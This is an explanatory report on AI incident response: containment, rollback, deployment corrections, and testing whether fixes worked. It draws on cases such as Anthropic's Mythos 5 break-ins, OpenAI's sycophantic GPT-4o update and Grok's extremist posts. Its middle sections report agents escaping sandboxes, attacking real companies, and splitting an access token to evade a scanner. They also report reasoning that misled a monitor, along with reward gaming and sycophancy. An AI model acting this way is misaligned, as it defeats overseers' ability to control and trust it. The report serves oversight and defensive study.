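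A model's written reasoning can mislead monitoring software as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the harm as unreal.

Researchers also looked beyond the model's text, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. The translations sometimes contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak support for the view that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

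Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than reruns or internal readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a fair point about the risk of misreading a method, but reruns have a strong advantage in showing why a model acted, because they don't depend on the model knowing or reporting its own reasons. Written reasoning is most useful as a source of hypotheses. If a model writes that it attacked because it thought it had permission, clearly refusing permission should stop the attack, and for Opus 4.7 it did. If a model writes that it attacked because nothing was real, signs of reality should stop the attack, but for Mythos 5 only the most explicit statement that the situation was real did.

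Reruns from edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a language model graded most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

### Confidence about who acted and why

For each incident, Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an AI agent performed the actions and their confidence in the stated reason. A high rating for the reason requires a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Of the 16 entries in their table, 13 have a high rating for who acted. Only one has a high rating for the reason, and it comes from economic experiments on pricing agents. Eight have a low rating for the reason.

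Attributing an incident is easier than explaining it. A log can show that a command came from a particular session, and the victim's records can confirm it. Explaining why it was sent requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and few investigators have done this. Attribution can still fail when the people behind an agent are unknown. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence in both the attribution and the explanation of an agent's post attacking a volunteer programmer, because the agent's operator was anonymous.

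Separate confidence ratings for what happened and why prevent doubt about one from spreading to the other. When Anthropic revised its explanation, the findings about which models had entered which systems did not change. Similarly, investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion agree that OpenAI's agents carried it out but dispute what the agents were trying to achieve. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in the explanation of Anthropic's four incidents as medium, even though the company ran controlled comparisons. That seems right while only Anthropic has published such comparisons and METR's independent review is still under way.

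A developer can write its own findings in the same form. For the vanishing files, the company might record with high confidence that the assistant issued the delete commands, because they appear in the log of every session it checked. It might record with medium confidence that the instruction to finish without asking questions contributed, because removing it cut deletions from 40 to 5 in 1,000 replays, but all the replays were of one customer's session. The next test is to repeat the comparison on other customers' drives. The first finding is enough to justify switching off the delete command, but rewriting the instructions as a lasting fix depends on the second.

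## Containing an incident and correcting its cause

A developer often has to act before it has finished its analysis. Thirty customers of the office assistant lost files in two months. At that rate, about ten more will lose files if the company spends three weeks preparing a fix, whereas it can switch off the delete command in minutes. While harm continues, it is usually right to contain the incident first and fix the cause once the company knows what to change.

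### Which to do first

Containment should leave the evidence intact. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that in the first six hours, before anyone settles on an explanation, a developer save its logs, record which versions were running and pause access to the model. Xiyue offers this as an early proposal for criticism, but the order makes sense because containment measures such as restarting a server can destroy evidence.

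Sometimes a fix is as quick as containment. If replays show that one new line in the standing instructions causes most of the deletions, the company can remove that line instead of disabling the command, and customers keep the feature. It should still disable the command if the losses are serious, because the analysis might be wrong.

Containment can also come too late. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a user who gets a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. If the user has already circulated the design, closing the account won't get it back. The developer can restrict access so that nobody else obtains a similar design, but it still has to change the model.

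Lifting containment is a separate decision. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that responders who relax containment before removing the threat recreate the conditions they started with. The paper is about catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, but the warning also applies to the office assistant. If the company turns the delete command back on without changing the model, tool or instructions, the assistant will start deleting files again.

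How long responders should keep containment in place depends partly on whether the system is resisting them. When automated systems have run out of control together without resisting, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately resists, responders should escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system might have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere.

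### The deployment-corrections toolkit

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, produced the first detailed containment toolkit for advanced AI. Most research at the time was about testing models before release, but they asked what a developer could do if those tests missed something. The table applies their five kinds of restriction to the office assistant.

| What the developer restricts | Examples from the toolkit | For the vanishing files |
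|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people, or keep access only for an approved list | Leave the delete command on only for firms with working backups |
| Frequency of use | Cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Allow each customer five deletions a day |
| Capabilities and features | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, limit its autonomy | Make the assistant ask before every deletion |
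| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit the tools the model can reach | Switch off the delete command |
| Availability | Take the model off the market, power it down, destroy it | Withdraw the assistant |

The cap on deletions would do little here, because a single deletion can remove a folder of contracts. Caps work better against harm that grows with volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. Asking users to confirm every deletion keeps the feature but relies on them to read the prompt, and they may stop reading it after many requests.

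O'Brien and colleagues place these measures within four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for acting, names who can decide, and agrees with customers on substitutes for the model. In monitoring and analysis, it detects incidents and sorts real ones from false alarms. Execution covers containment and remediation, their term for repairing the underlying fault. Recovery and follow-up includes restoring the service, notifying customers, paying refunds where contracts require them, and reviewing what went wrong. There is no separate stage for judging whether a fix worked, but O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, before a model returns to service.

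Setting a trigger is hard. In one of their invented scenarios, the system cuts off all but essential customers when the share of answers that users mark as unsatisfactory reaches 3 percent. A fault starts to spoil 15 percent of answers, but only about a tenth of those reach a person who could mark them, and the rest go straight into other software. If the rate is calculated as a share of all answers, it reaches only 1.5 percent, and the limit trips about an hour later, when the fault has spread to 30 percent of answers.

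In the same scenario, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the security team shuts the model down without them, as the plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to the cord on Toyota's production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line. They let each developer decide who should hold the power, but insist that the developer decide before an incident.

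The toolkit works only while the developer controls access, so it can't be used to recall a model whose weights are public. It also depends on the developer knowing who its users are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government ordered the company to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so in June 2026 it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

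The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, several weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the withdrawal did little to improve safety. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and a US government testing centre examined it. The classifier passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which still disrupts customers' work.

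### Returning to an earlier version

Sending blocked requests to an older model is a partial rollback. In a full rollback, the developer returns every customer to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after its flattering GPT-4o update. If the old version is still running, engineers change the routing so that new requests go to it. This can take minutes, and it works even if nobody knows what caused the fault, provided the old version doesn't have the same fault.

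An agent is harder to roll back than a model alone because it has other parts. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as a recovery procedure that developers should test in advance. Besides the old configuration, they may need matching versions of the tools, the settings that turn features on and off, the routing, and any steps that convert stored data between formats.

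Suppose the June release of the office assistant keeps notes on each customer's filing habits in a format that the May release can't read. To roll back to the May release, the company has to convert the notes or restore a copy from before the June release. If on 20 June it restores a copy from 1 June, customers lose 19 days of notes. The rollback won't bring back the deleted contracts, because those were on the customers' drives. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and the developer should identify them before launch and control them more strictly.

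Customers also lose whatever the newer version did better, and applications they adjusted for it may work badly with the old one. The old version may have faults that the new one corrected. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a contract guaranteeing minimum uptime can push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early, and suggest including an exception for emergencies.

An earlier version of a model may have the same problem. Anthropic could not have stopped the break-ins by replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7, because Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company. In O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit, a developer can withdraw several versions at once when it is unclear whether the earlier ones are safe.

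Developers can also roll back training without affecting customers. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before it had learned these habits. The company also changed the training tasks, since otherwise the model might well have picked up the habits again.

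### What later playbooks add

The 2023 toolkit restricts what customers can do with a released model. But in most of the 2026 incidents, a developer or an outside evaluator was running the model, often before release, so there were no customers to cut off. Gekker and colleagues therefore list measures for the developer's own systems, such as freezing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), isolating the servers that run a model, and returning to a checkpoint known to be safe. They also distinguish the developer's role from that of a company using the model, which may have to disable an application, and that of a victim, which may need help identifying its attacker. They want developers to rehearse these decisions in exercises before adopting a standard playbook.

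Gruetzemacher calls a 2025 playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thorough, and more specific than two plans that RAND, a policy research institute, issued the same year. Gruetzemacher's framework adds a scale of severity. The lowest class includes automatic kill switches, isolation and human checkpoints. The highest includes shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A developer could take most measures in the lowest class on its own, but measures in the higher classes need governments.

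Companies' own plans have been less detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's escalation procedures at 50 percent, partly because Anthropic promised to develop procedures instead of describing existing ones. Its policy listed pausing training and restricting access as possible responses but gave little detail on anything else. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring each newly found way around a model's safeguards by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe cases, the company will begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. This is closer to a plan that specifies when to act, but it covers people misusing a model, not a model misbehaving unprompted.

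### Where a developer can remove a cause

After containing an incident, a developer can correct its cause in several places. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large company.

| Where | Example of a correction | Speed | How easily it can be undone | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | Check that a test is solvable; let the model end a broken one | Days for one task, weeks for thousands | Easily | The model may give up on hard tasks |
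| Grading and reward | Stop rewarding invented figures | Hours to change, weeks to retrain | Only by returning to a checkpoint | The model games the new reward |
| Training data | Add examples of stopping at a limit | Weeks | Only by returning to a checkpoint | Unrelated behaviour changes |
| Permissions and test environment | Block internet access by default | Hours to weeks | Easily | Legitimate work fails; a persistent model hunts for gaps |
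| Instructions | State which systems are off limits | Minutes | At once | The model may lose track of them in a long task |
| Monitoring | Stop a run when it leaves its permitted area | Days to weeks | Easily | False alarms; in training, the model may learn to evade the monitor |
| Staff procedure | Require a reason for dismissing an alert | Days to introduce, months to become habit | Easily, and it may lapse unnoticed | Slower work and tired reviewers |

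Changing the instructions is the easiest place to start, and small differences in wording can matter. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the new wording still applies, but the old wording would be false and might lead the model to doubt whether what it sees is real.

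Correcting grading and reward is slower but can change the model's habits. Anthropic reports that training tasks which a model can cheat on, or can't complete without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that monitoring or review had identified as open to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

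The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what caused the break-ins of 2026, because ordinary training mixes a few faulty environments with many sound ones. Anthropic says only that imperfect quality control may have contributed.

Some training faults came from how people worked. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. But reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty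 environments in training. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

A developer can make more than one correction. For the vanishing files, the company can change the instructions today, rebuild the delete tool next week and retrain the model for the next release, logging the date of each change.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause inside the company. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company allowed its staff to use it in a limited, monitored way. The model was much more persistent than its predecessors, which usually stopped when they hit a barrier.

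During one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to submit through the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results through GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already copied the method. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, explaining openly that it was avoiding the scanner.

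OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes before restoring it. It built tests from the observed failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI said it based its decision to resume on a test that replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

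Replay is a better basis for a restart than installing new safeguards alone, but OpenAI published neither the number of replays nor the monitor's success rate. The model didn't always repeat the same action in the replays, partly because of chance. Luck also kept the severity of some misses low. In one near miss that the new monitor did not prevent, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the harm was small because the command timed out.

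OpenAI reported no serious circumvention after redeploying the model, but that report covers only use by its staff. That same month, other OpenAI agents escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Safeguards on one use of a model don't protect its other uses unless the company extends them.

### Anthropic's pauses and restarts

Anthropic found the same kind of gap. In April 2026 it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most teams had done so by early summer. The company judged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

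After the break-ins of July came to light, the company stopped several activities and set separate conditions for restarting each of them.

| Activity | Condition for restarting | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models | A real-time classifier that blocks escape attempts; a search of recent test records; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
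| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | Partners follow new rules on isolation, checks, scope and monitoring | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments | A version of the classifier adapted so as not to teach the model to evade it | Mostly running |
| The remaining high-risk environments | Manual review for some, an updated classifier for others | Paused |

Under the new rules, partners have to run cyber tests in sandboxes that have no internet access by default and verify the configuration before each evaluation. Before a series of tests, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They have to confirm that each exercise is solvable, since agents often look for another way to complete the task when a target is offline. A monitor must end any run that goes outside its permitted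 scope.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was the second major AI company to reveal that it had temporarily stopped some advanced training, after OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Anthropic's pause covered higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning (training through rewards) of unreleased models, rather than all training. A company may be more willing to use a limited pause because it disrupts less work, but the pause works only if the company correctly identifies which environments are dangerous.

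Anthropic's published conditions mostly concern measures it had to put in place, and they set no limit on how often a model could misbehave after the restart. In September, Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This supports the decision to resume, although the monitors' main test used cases the company already knew about. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records from training and evaluations and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

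When most of the work resumed, Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved recklessly. The restart relied on stronger barriers because Anthropic had not yet corrected the models. That is defensible as long as the barriers stay in place for every model that needs them, including models that outside partners run.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted outsiders to help validate a model before it returned to use. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that an outsider approved these restarts. Anthropic had arranged for METR to investigate the July incidents independently but resumed its evaluations and most of its training before that investigation was complete.

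## What it means for a fix to have worked

When a developer ends a pause or turns a feature back on, it usually says that its fix works. That statement combines several claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for the others. *Assessing Responses to Problems* (Eck, 2017), a guide for police, separates two of them, whether the problem declined and whether the planned response caused the decline. An AI developer has more to check, because a blocked agent can try another route, customers lose features to safeguards, and a new model may be released before the developer has finished measuring the fix's effect.

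The table splits the claim into six questions and applies them to the vanishing files. The company can honestly answer yes to one question and then find that the answer to the next is no.

| Question | A yes for the vanishing files | How the next answer can still be no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company carry out the measure? | The rebuilt delete tool is running for every customer | Files keep vanishing, because most of the losses came from a separate tool that merges folders |
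| Did the problem shrink? | Losses fall from 15 to 5 per 1,000 clean-up requests | A more cautious model came out the same week, and replays show that it does as well with the old tool |
| Did it shrink because of the measure? | Putting the old tool back in replays brings the deletions back | The assistant now makes room by clearing out customers' mailboxes |
| Did the behaviour stop, without moving or becoming harder to see? | Losses haven't risen elsewhere, and spot checks find no hidden ones | The assistant turns down half of all legitimate clean-up requests |
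| Is the cost acceptable? | Wrongful refusals rise only from 2 to 3 percent | The fix relied on an instruction that the next model often ignores |
| Does the fix hold in the next release? | The new model passes on all fifty recorded drives | The company has to ask again at the release after that |

### Whether the measure happened and the problem shrank

Eck distinguishes a process evaluation, which checks whether people did what they had planned, from an impact evaluation, which checks what happened to the problem. He illustrates the difference with an invented example that draws on a real project in London. Police plan to arrest street prostitutes in one neighbourhood. Engineers will then alter the roads so that customers can't easily circle the block, and a charity will offer job training. Instead, the roadworks come before the arrests, police arrest only a fraction of the women, and none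 of the women seeks the training. Yet the number of women counted working there falls from 23 to 10.

According to Eck, police often don't need to know why a problem shrank, as long as it shrank enough and nobody plans to use the response again. The cause usually matters to a developer, because every release either keeps the fix or drops it. If the company behind the office assistant doesn't know whether the rebuilt tool or the new instructions stopped the deletions, it doesn't know which to keep in the next release.

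Eck wants the team to set the smallest acceptable reduction during scanning, which also stops it from choosing a target that its results happen to meet. The team has to choose its measure just as carefully, especially when the harm is rare. Eck's full guide, published by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, describes the response to the 2004 drowning of 23 Chinese immigrants who were gathering shellfish in the United Kingdom. Counting drownings would have made any response look effective, because so many deaths in one event were unlikely to recur even if police did nothing. The evaluators instead counted calls to the coastal rescue service, which fell substantially.

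If a developer's agent has broken into a hospital's network once, a year without a second break-in would be weak evidence that the fix worked, so the developer can count near misses in the same way.

### Whether the measure was the cause

Eck sets four conditions for concluding that a response caused a problem to decline. There has to be an explanation of how the response works. The problem has to be smaller where the response is present than where it is absent. The decline has to come after the response, and nothing else should explain it equally well. Nobody can rule out every other explanation, so he compares recommending a response to placing a bet.

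In one project, thefts from vehicles dropped after security cameras were installed. Two more years of figures showed that the drop had begun a year before the cameras arrived, and that thefts had gone up and down before then too. The cameras may still have helped, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that they did. Supporters of new police strategies made a similar mistake in the 1990s. Several American cities introduced the strategies in the middle of the decade, a couple of years after homicides had begun to fall, and supporters credited them with the rest of the decline.

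Eck allows a decline to start slightly before the response if publicity came first. Drivers who hear about a coming crackdown may drink less before the first roadblock goes up, so he counts the publicity as part of the response. With an AI product, publicity mainly affects the users. If newspapers report that the office assistant deletes contracts, cautious customers will stop asking it to clear space, and losses will fall before the company has changed anything. Dividing losses by the number of clean-up requests corrects for the drop in requests but not for which customers stopped asking, and those customers may have the fullest drives and the most to lose.

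For most developers, the likeliest rival explanation is the rest of the release, and well-designed replays can help to rule it out.

### Displacement and its opposite

Even a fix that clearly caused a decline may only have moved the behaviour, which police researchers call displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of their crimes. The table also shows how often evaluators found each form when they looked for it. The percentages come from Guerette and Bowers's review of 102 evaluations, which the Center summarises in *The Evidence on Displacement*.

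| What changes | Share of checks that found it | What it could look like for the vanishing files |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 36% | The assistant respects the folder limit at first and breaks it hours into a session |
| Target | 33% | It spares contracts and deletes old invoices |
| Type of offence | 26% | It stops deleting, and tells the user it has freed space when it hasn't |
| Place | 23% | It leaves the shared drive alone and deletes from the user's laptop |
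| Method | 22% | It compresses files into copies that nobody can open |

Across all 572 checks, evaluators found displacement 26 percent of the time and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, 27 percent of the time. Diffusion means that crime also falls in places, or in ways, that the response didn't target. During a crackdown on drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, for example, general disorder also fell in the surrounding areas.

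Some displacement leaves people better off. If a project prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more occur nearby, there are still 50 fewer overall. The Center calls displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer, less serious or less harmful to the community, and malign when it makes matters worse. By that standard, a developer should worry most about a fix that replaces a visible fault with a hidden one, even if the number of detected incidents falls. Penalising a model's visible bad reasoning carries this risk, and Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the result to how offenders can adapt to punishment.

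It is less clear how often developers should expect displacement. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it as the standard consequence of blocking opportunities, with new routes appearing when one is closed. In the evidence from policing, it is the exception. New identification rules in Sweden, for instance, greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes they thought fraudsters might turn to. Guidance from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement is uncommon because offenders prefer places and methods they know, learning new ones takes time and effort, and many crimes happen only because they were easy.

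Most of these reasons are weaker for an AI agent. A capable model has learned about thousands of methods in training and can try another in seconds. OpenAI's long-running model got past a scanner by splitting an access token in two. But an agent usually has a reason to look for another route only while its task is unfinished. In Anthropic's reruns, the internal research model stopped every time once it had permission to end a broken task. Displacement is therefore probably more likely after a fix that only blocks a route than after one that also gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. A developer can't tell from the 26 percent figure which of these to expect. The figure may be too low even for crime, since offenders sometimes move to places or offences for which evaluators have no data.

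Among offenders, diffusion seems to happen because they overestimate how far a new measure reaches or decide that crime is no longer worth the trouble. In AI models, it probably happens through training. A model that has learned to ask before deleting files may also start to ask before sending emails. That would be welcome, but it can distort the assessment. If the company uses unrequested emails to estimate what would have happened without the fix, and these fall as well, the fix will look less effective than it was.

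A developer also needs to measure the harm a fix does. The company could end wrongful deletions by having the assistant refuse every clean-up request, and the answers to the first four questions in the table would all be yes, but the assistant would also be refusing legitimate requests. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that a project can be a failure even when it prevents more crime than it displaces, if its financial and intangible costs were too high, and leaves that judgement to the people running the project. A developer can at least decide beforehand how many refusals of legitimate requests it would accept for each wrongful deletion it prevents.

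### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is one of the best-documented cases of a fault that passed a developer's checks. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

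The company had put the update through several kinds of check:

- **Fixed tests** of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, so they had little to do with flattery.
- **A/B tests**, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, suggested that people liked it.
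- **Hands-on testing** by staff produced the only warning. Some testers said that the model felt slightly off, though their concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no launch test for it. The company released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

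The A/B test, which counted most in the decision to launch, was poorly suited to catching the sycophancy because it measured user approval, which the training also rewarded. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A test that shares a weakness with the training will tend to miss the faults that the training produces.

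OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback is easy to assess as containment because it clearly removed the faulty version from ChatGPT. But it could only restore the level of sycophancy that GPT-4o had shown before the update.

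As a lasting fix, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the new model in August, included results from sycophancy tests. It explained that OpenAI had scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The test results, where lower is better, looked strong.

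| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast version | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Share of sycophantic answers in early A/B tests | Baseline | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | Not reported |

Sycophancy therefore probably shrank, and by a similar proportion in prepared conversations and in real use. But the 69 and 75 percent reductions are relative to the most recent GPT-4o, which remained after the rollback. They measure improvement on the model's ordinary behaviour, not how well OpenAI repaired the April update, which nobody had been using for three months.

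The cause is less certain. Training against sycophancy is a plausible explanation, and OpenAI noted that changes in training affect a model's answers more than changes to its instructions do. But GPT-5 also differed from earlier models in many other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish results for GPT-5 without the sycophancy training, which would be needed to isolate that training's effect.

Outsiders also can't rule out that some sycophancy became harder to detect. OpenAI doesn't explain how closely its test score resembled the one it used as a reward. If they were similar, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scorer recognised while keeping some that it missed. Sampling real conversations shows that the improvement extended beyond prepared questions, but it doesn't reveal flattery that the scorer misses. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that sycophancy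 in the fast version "still isn't great". That is one person's impression, but the only warning in April was also an impression.

The change also had a drawback. OpenAI removed its older models from the ChatGPT menu when it launched GPT-5, and Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, described a swift backlash from people who found the new model stiff and robotic compared with GPT-4o. Other differences between the models may explain some of that reaction. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that some users regarded sycophantic replies as therapeutic. It recommends adapting the model to the context rather than eliminating sycophancy altogether. A developer that counts every warm reply as a fault will overstate its progress and underestimate what users lost.

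### Following sycophancy into later releases

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's later reports whether the improvement lasted. In October 2025, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. This was a related but different problem, because a model that handles a crisis well can still praise a bad business plan.

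OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it, but readers can't extend the series of sycophancy scores that began with 0.145 and 0.052. The closest published measure is emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, which OpenAI tests alongside mental health and self-harm. In these tests, a simulated user holds a long and deliberately difficult conversation with the model, and a grader reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy.

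OpenAI's August results for self-harm show how quickly a gain can shrink. In prepared conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy in 14.8 percent of messages after its May update and 3.3 percent after its June update. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users, broke the policy in 9.9 percent, an increase OpenAI calls statistically significant. But the company's live experiments showed no increase in bad responses, and it is investigating why the results differ. The prepared conversations are much harder than ordinary use, so the new model may be worse only in situations that few users reach. The live experiments may also be too small to detect a change in such rare responses.

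Readers who compare scores from separate reports can get even the direction of a trend wrong. OpenAI's August report gives GPT-5.3 Instant a self-harm score of 0.816 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.901 on the same test, which is an improvement. The May report gave GPT-5.3 Instant 0.924, so a reader who compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's would conclude that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and data change over time, and that scores from different reports are generally not comparable. The warning is reasonable, but it means that only OpenAI can say whether a fix from two reports ago still holds.

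*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's ten-point sycophancy scale, where lower is better, across roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each model. The scores are comparable because the same audit covered both models, but the difference is small and comes without a margin of error, so it may not reflect a real change. Anthropic also defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, which doesn't obviously cover urging somebody to act on impulse. And an average can improve while a few very bad conversations get worse.

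### Grok in May and July 2025

OpenAI's fix was hard to judge because its measurements kept changing. With Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, it is hard to tell whether the next incident involved the same problem the fix addressed.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's instructions early that morning without authorisation and had got around its review process. The company said it would publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

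On 8 July, less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later, xAI said that a code update on the night of 7 July had restored old instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. As a result, xAI explained, Grok echoed extremist users. The company said that it had identified the responsible lines by experiment, that the underlying model was not at fault, and that the update had been live for 16 hours.

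If the problem in May was an employee evading review, the July incident was a different problem and the May measures didn't fail, because on xAI's account nobody evaded review in July. The second incident also doesn't look like displacement, since nothing suggests that tighter review in May led to the code update in July.

If the company defines the problem by situation and behaviour, the July incident was a repeat of the one in May. Both times, a bot that posts in public received new instructions, apparently without an adequate test of what it would then write, and it posted extremist material. This definition is more useful because it suggests a measure that would have covered both incidents: xAI could test the bot on several hundred sample posts whenever its instructions change, whoever or whatever changed them. The May measures mostly controlled who could edit the instructions and did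 little to check the effect of an edit.

The three measures should also be judged separately. xAI published Grok's instructions, but that helps outsiders only if the published text contains everything the bot reads, and the lines xAI blamed came from old code. Publication also did little good when xAI changed the published text. Shortly before the July incident, the company added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Anyone could read the line, but it stayed until xAI removed it during the incident.

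Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI tightened its review process, and the July incident was a poor test of it because the cause lay elsewhere. The incident was a much better test of the monitoring team, whose job was to notice bad answers whatever their cause. The problem lasted sixteen hours, which is a long time for a team that is always on duty. But xAI's July explanation dealt mainly with the code and the instructions, so it remains unclear whether the team was fully at work by then. If it was, round-the-clock monitoring did badly, and if it wasn't, the incident is evidence only that xAI hadn't carried out its own measure.

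## How fixes are tested and what the tests can show

To judge a fix, a developer has to compare what happens with it to what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every test uses a substitute, such as an old recording, last month's count or customers who haven't received the fix yet. The table shows five ways to test a fix for the vanishing files, starting with the one that gives the weakest evidence that the fix reduces incidents in real use.

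| Design | What the company does | What a good result supports | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
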